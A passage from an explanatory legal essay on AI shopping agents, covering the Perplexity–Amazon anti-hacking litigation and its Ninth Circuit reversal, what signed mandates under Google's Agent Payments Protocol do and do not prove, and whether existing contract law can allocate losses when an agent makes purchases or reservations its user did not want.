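Recent US litigation has dealt with whether agents may enter websites, not with the contracts they make there. Perplexity, an AI company, offers an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon sued under a federal anti-hacking law and a similar California law. In March 2026, a federal district court ordered Perplexity to stop, as Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports. The court found that users' permission was probably not enough without Amazon's.

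The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, overturned that order on August 4, 2026. It held that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court calling the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

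This resembles the view of software in the electronic-contract statutes, but the court limited its ruling to access under the anti-hacking laws and the facts before it. It did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, such as negligence claims. It also noted that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks what legal claims Amazon could now bring against the users themselves.

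### What a signed payment mandate proves

Companies are also developing technical ways to record what a user authorized. Google announced one of them, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. It uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of a user's permission. A valid signature shows that a particular cryptographic key signed the record and that nobody has altered the record since. The first version of the protocol had three kinds:

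| Mandate | What it records | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Cart mandate | The exact items and price | The user approves a specific purchase |
| Intent mandate | Conditions for a later purchase, such as a maximum price | The agent will buy while the user is away |
| Payment mandate | That an agent took part, and whether the user was present | The card network and bank assess the payment |

A cart mandate is strong evidence of what the user approved. If a merchant holds one cart mandate but has charged for two orders, the merchant has good reason to suspect a duplicate. An intent mandate leaves more room for dispute. If a user signs a request for "a quiet hotel room near the station for under 150 euros", the signature can prove the price limit but not that a room above a bar meets the description. It also doesn't prove that the user read the text carefully or that the agent recorded the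 spoken request correctly.

Mandates also don't prevent every repeated purchase or all overspending. Someone still has to check whether an agent has already used a mandate, and add up the purchases made under different mandates. A mandate for a payment doesn't cover promises in the agent's emails or a reservation that carries no charge unless the user cancels it.

The protocol is a technical standard, so its legal effect depends on the parties' agreement and on local law. In states that have adopted the Uniform Act, a mandate could be evidence of who authorized an order. In a country that enacts UNCITRAL's model law, a platform's rules could make mandates the agreed procedure for attributing orders to users.

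### Whether existing law is enough

Lawyers disagree about how well these rules suit AI agents. Proskauer says the legal basis for electronic transactions in the United States is well established, and Cripps believes that treating AI as an instrument fits existing contract law in the UK. In its guide, UNCITRAL also assumes that existing law can handle unexpected outputs, but acknowledges that AI systems can be hard to explain and trace.

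Others argue that the fit is poor. FBT Gibbons' *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* points out that when a logged-in customer clicks "buy", US merchants can normally assume that the customer authorized the purchase. That assumption is weaker when an agent acts on broad instructions and inferred preferences. The article's main example is the March 2026 order against Perplexity, which has since been overturned on appeal, but the point about authority doesn't depend on that case. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* similarly argues that US courts can't reliably determine whether a contract exists if they can't tell who acted and with what permission.

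The first view is convincing about whether a contract can exist, since the US statutes clearly allow contracts without human review. The second is more convincing about who should bear the loss when an agent with broad instructions does something its user did not want. The 1999 drafters expected courts to adapt the rules to autonomous programs, but none of the rulings described here has done so for a contract made by a language model.

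Commitment chains are particularly difficult because the rules on mistake and unexpected actions depend largely on what each counterparty knew. In the roof example, each contractor saw one ordinary reservation and had no reason to suspect that the agent had made two others. The owner could therefore owe both unwanted fees, even if everyone agreed that the total was a mistake. The owner might still have a claim against the company that supplied the agent. UNCITRAL's model law leaves such claims to other law, and their success would depend on the supplier's contract terms and local rules about defective products and services.
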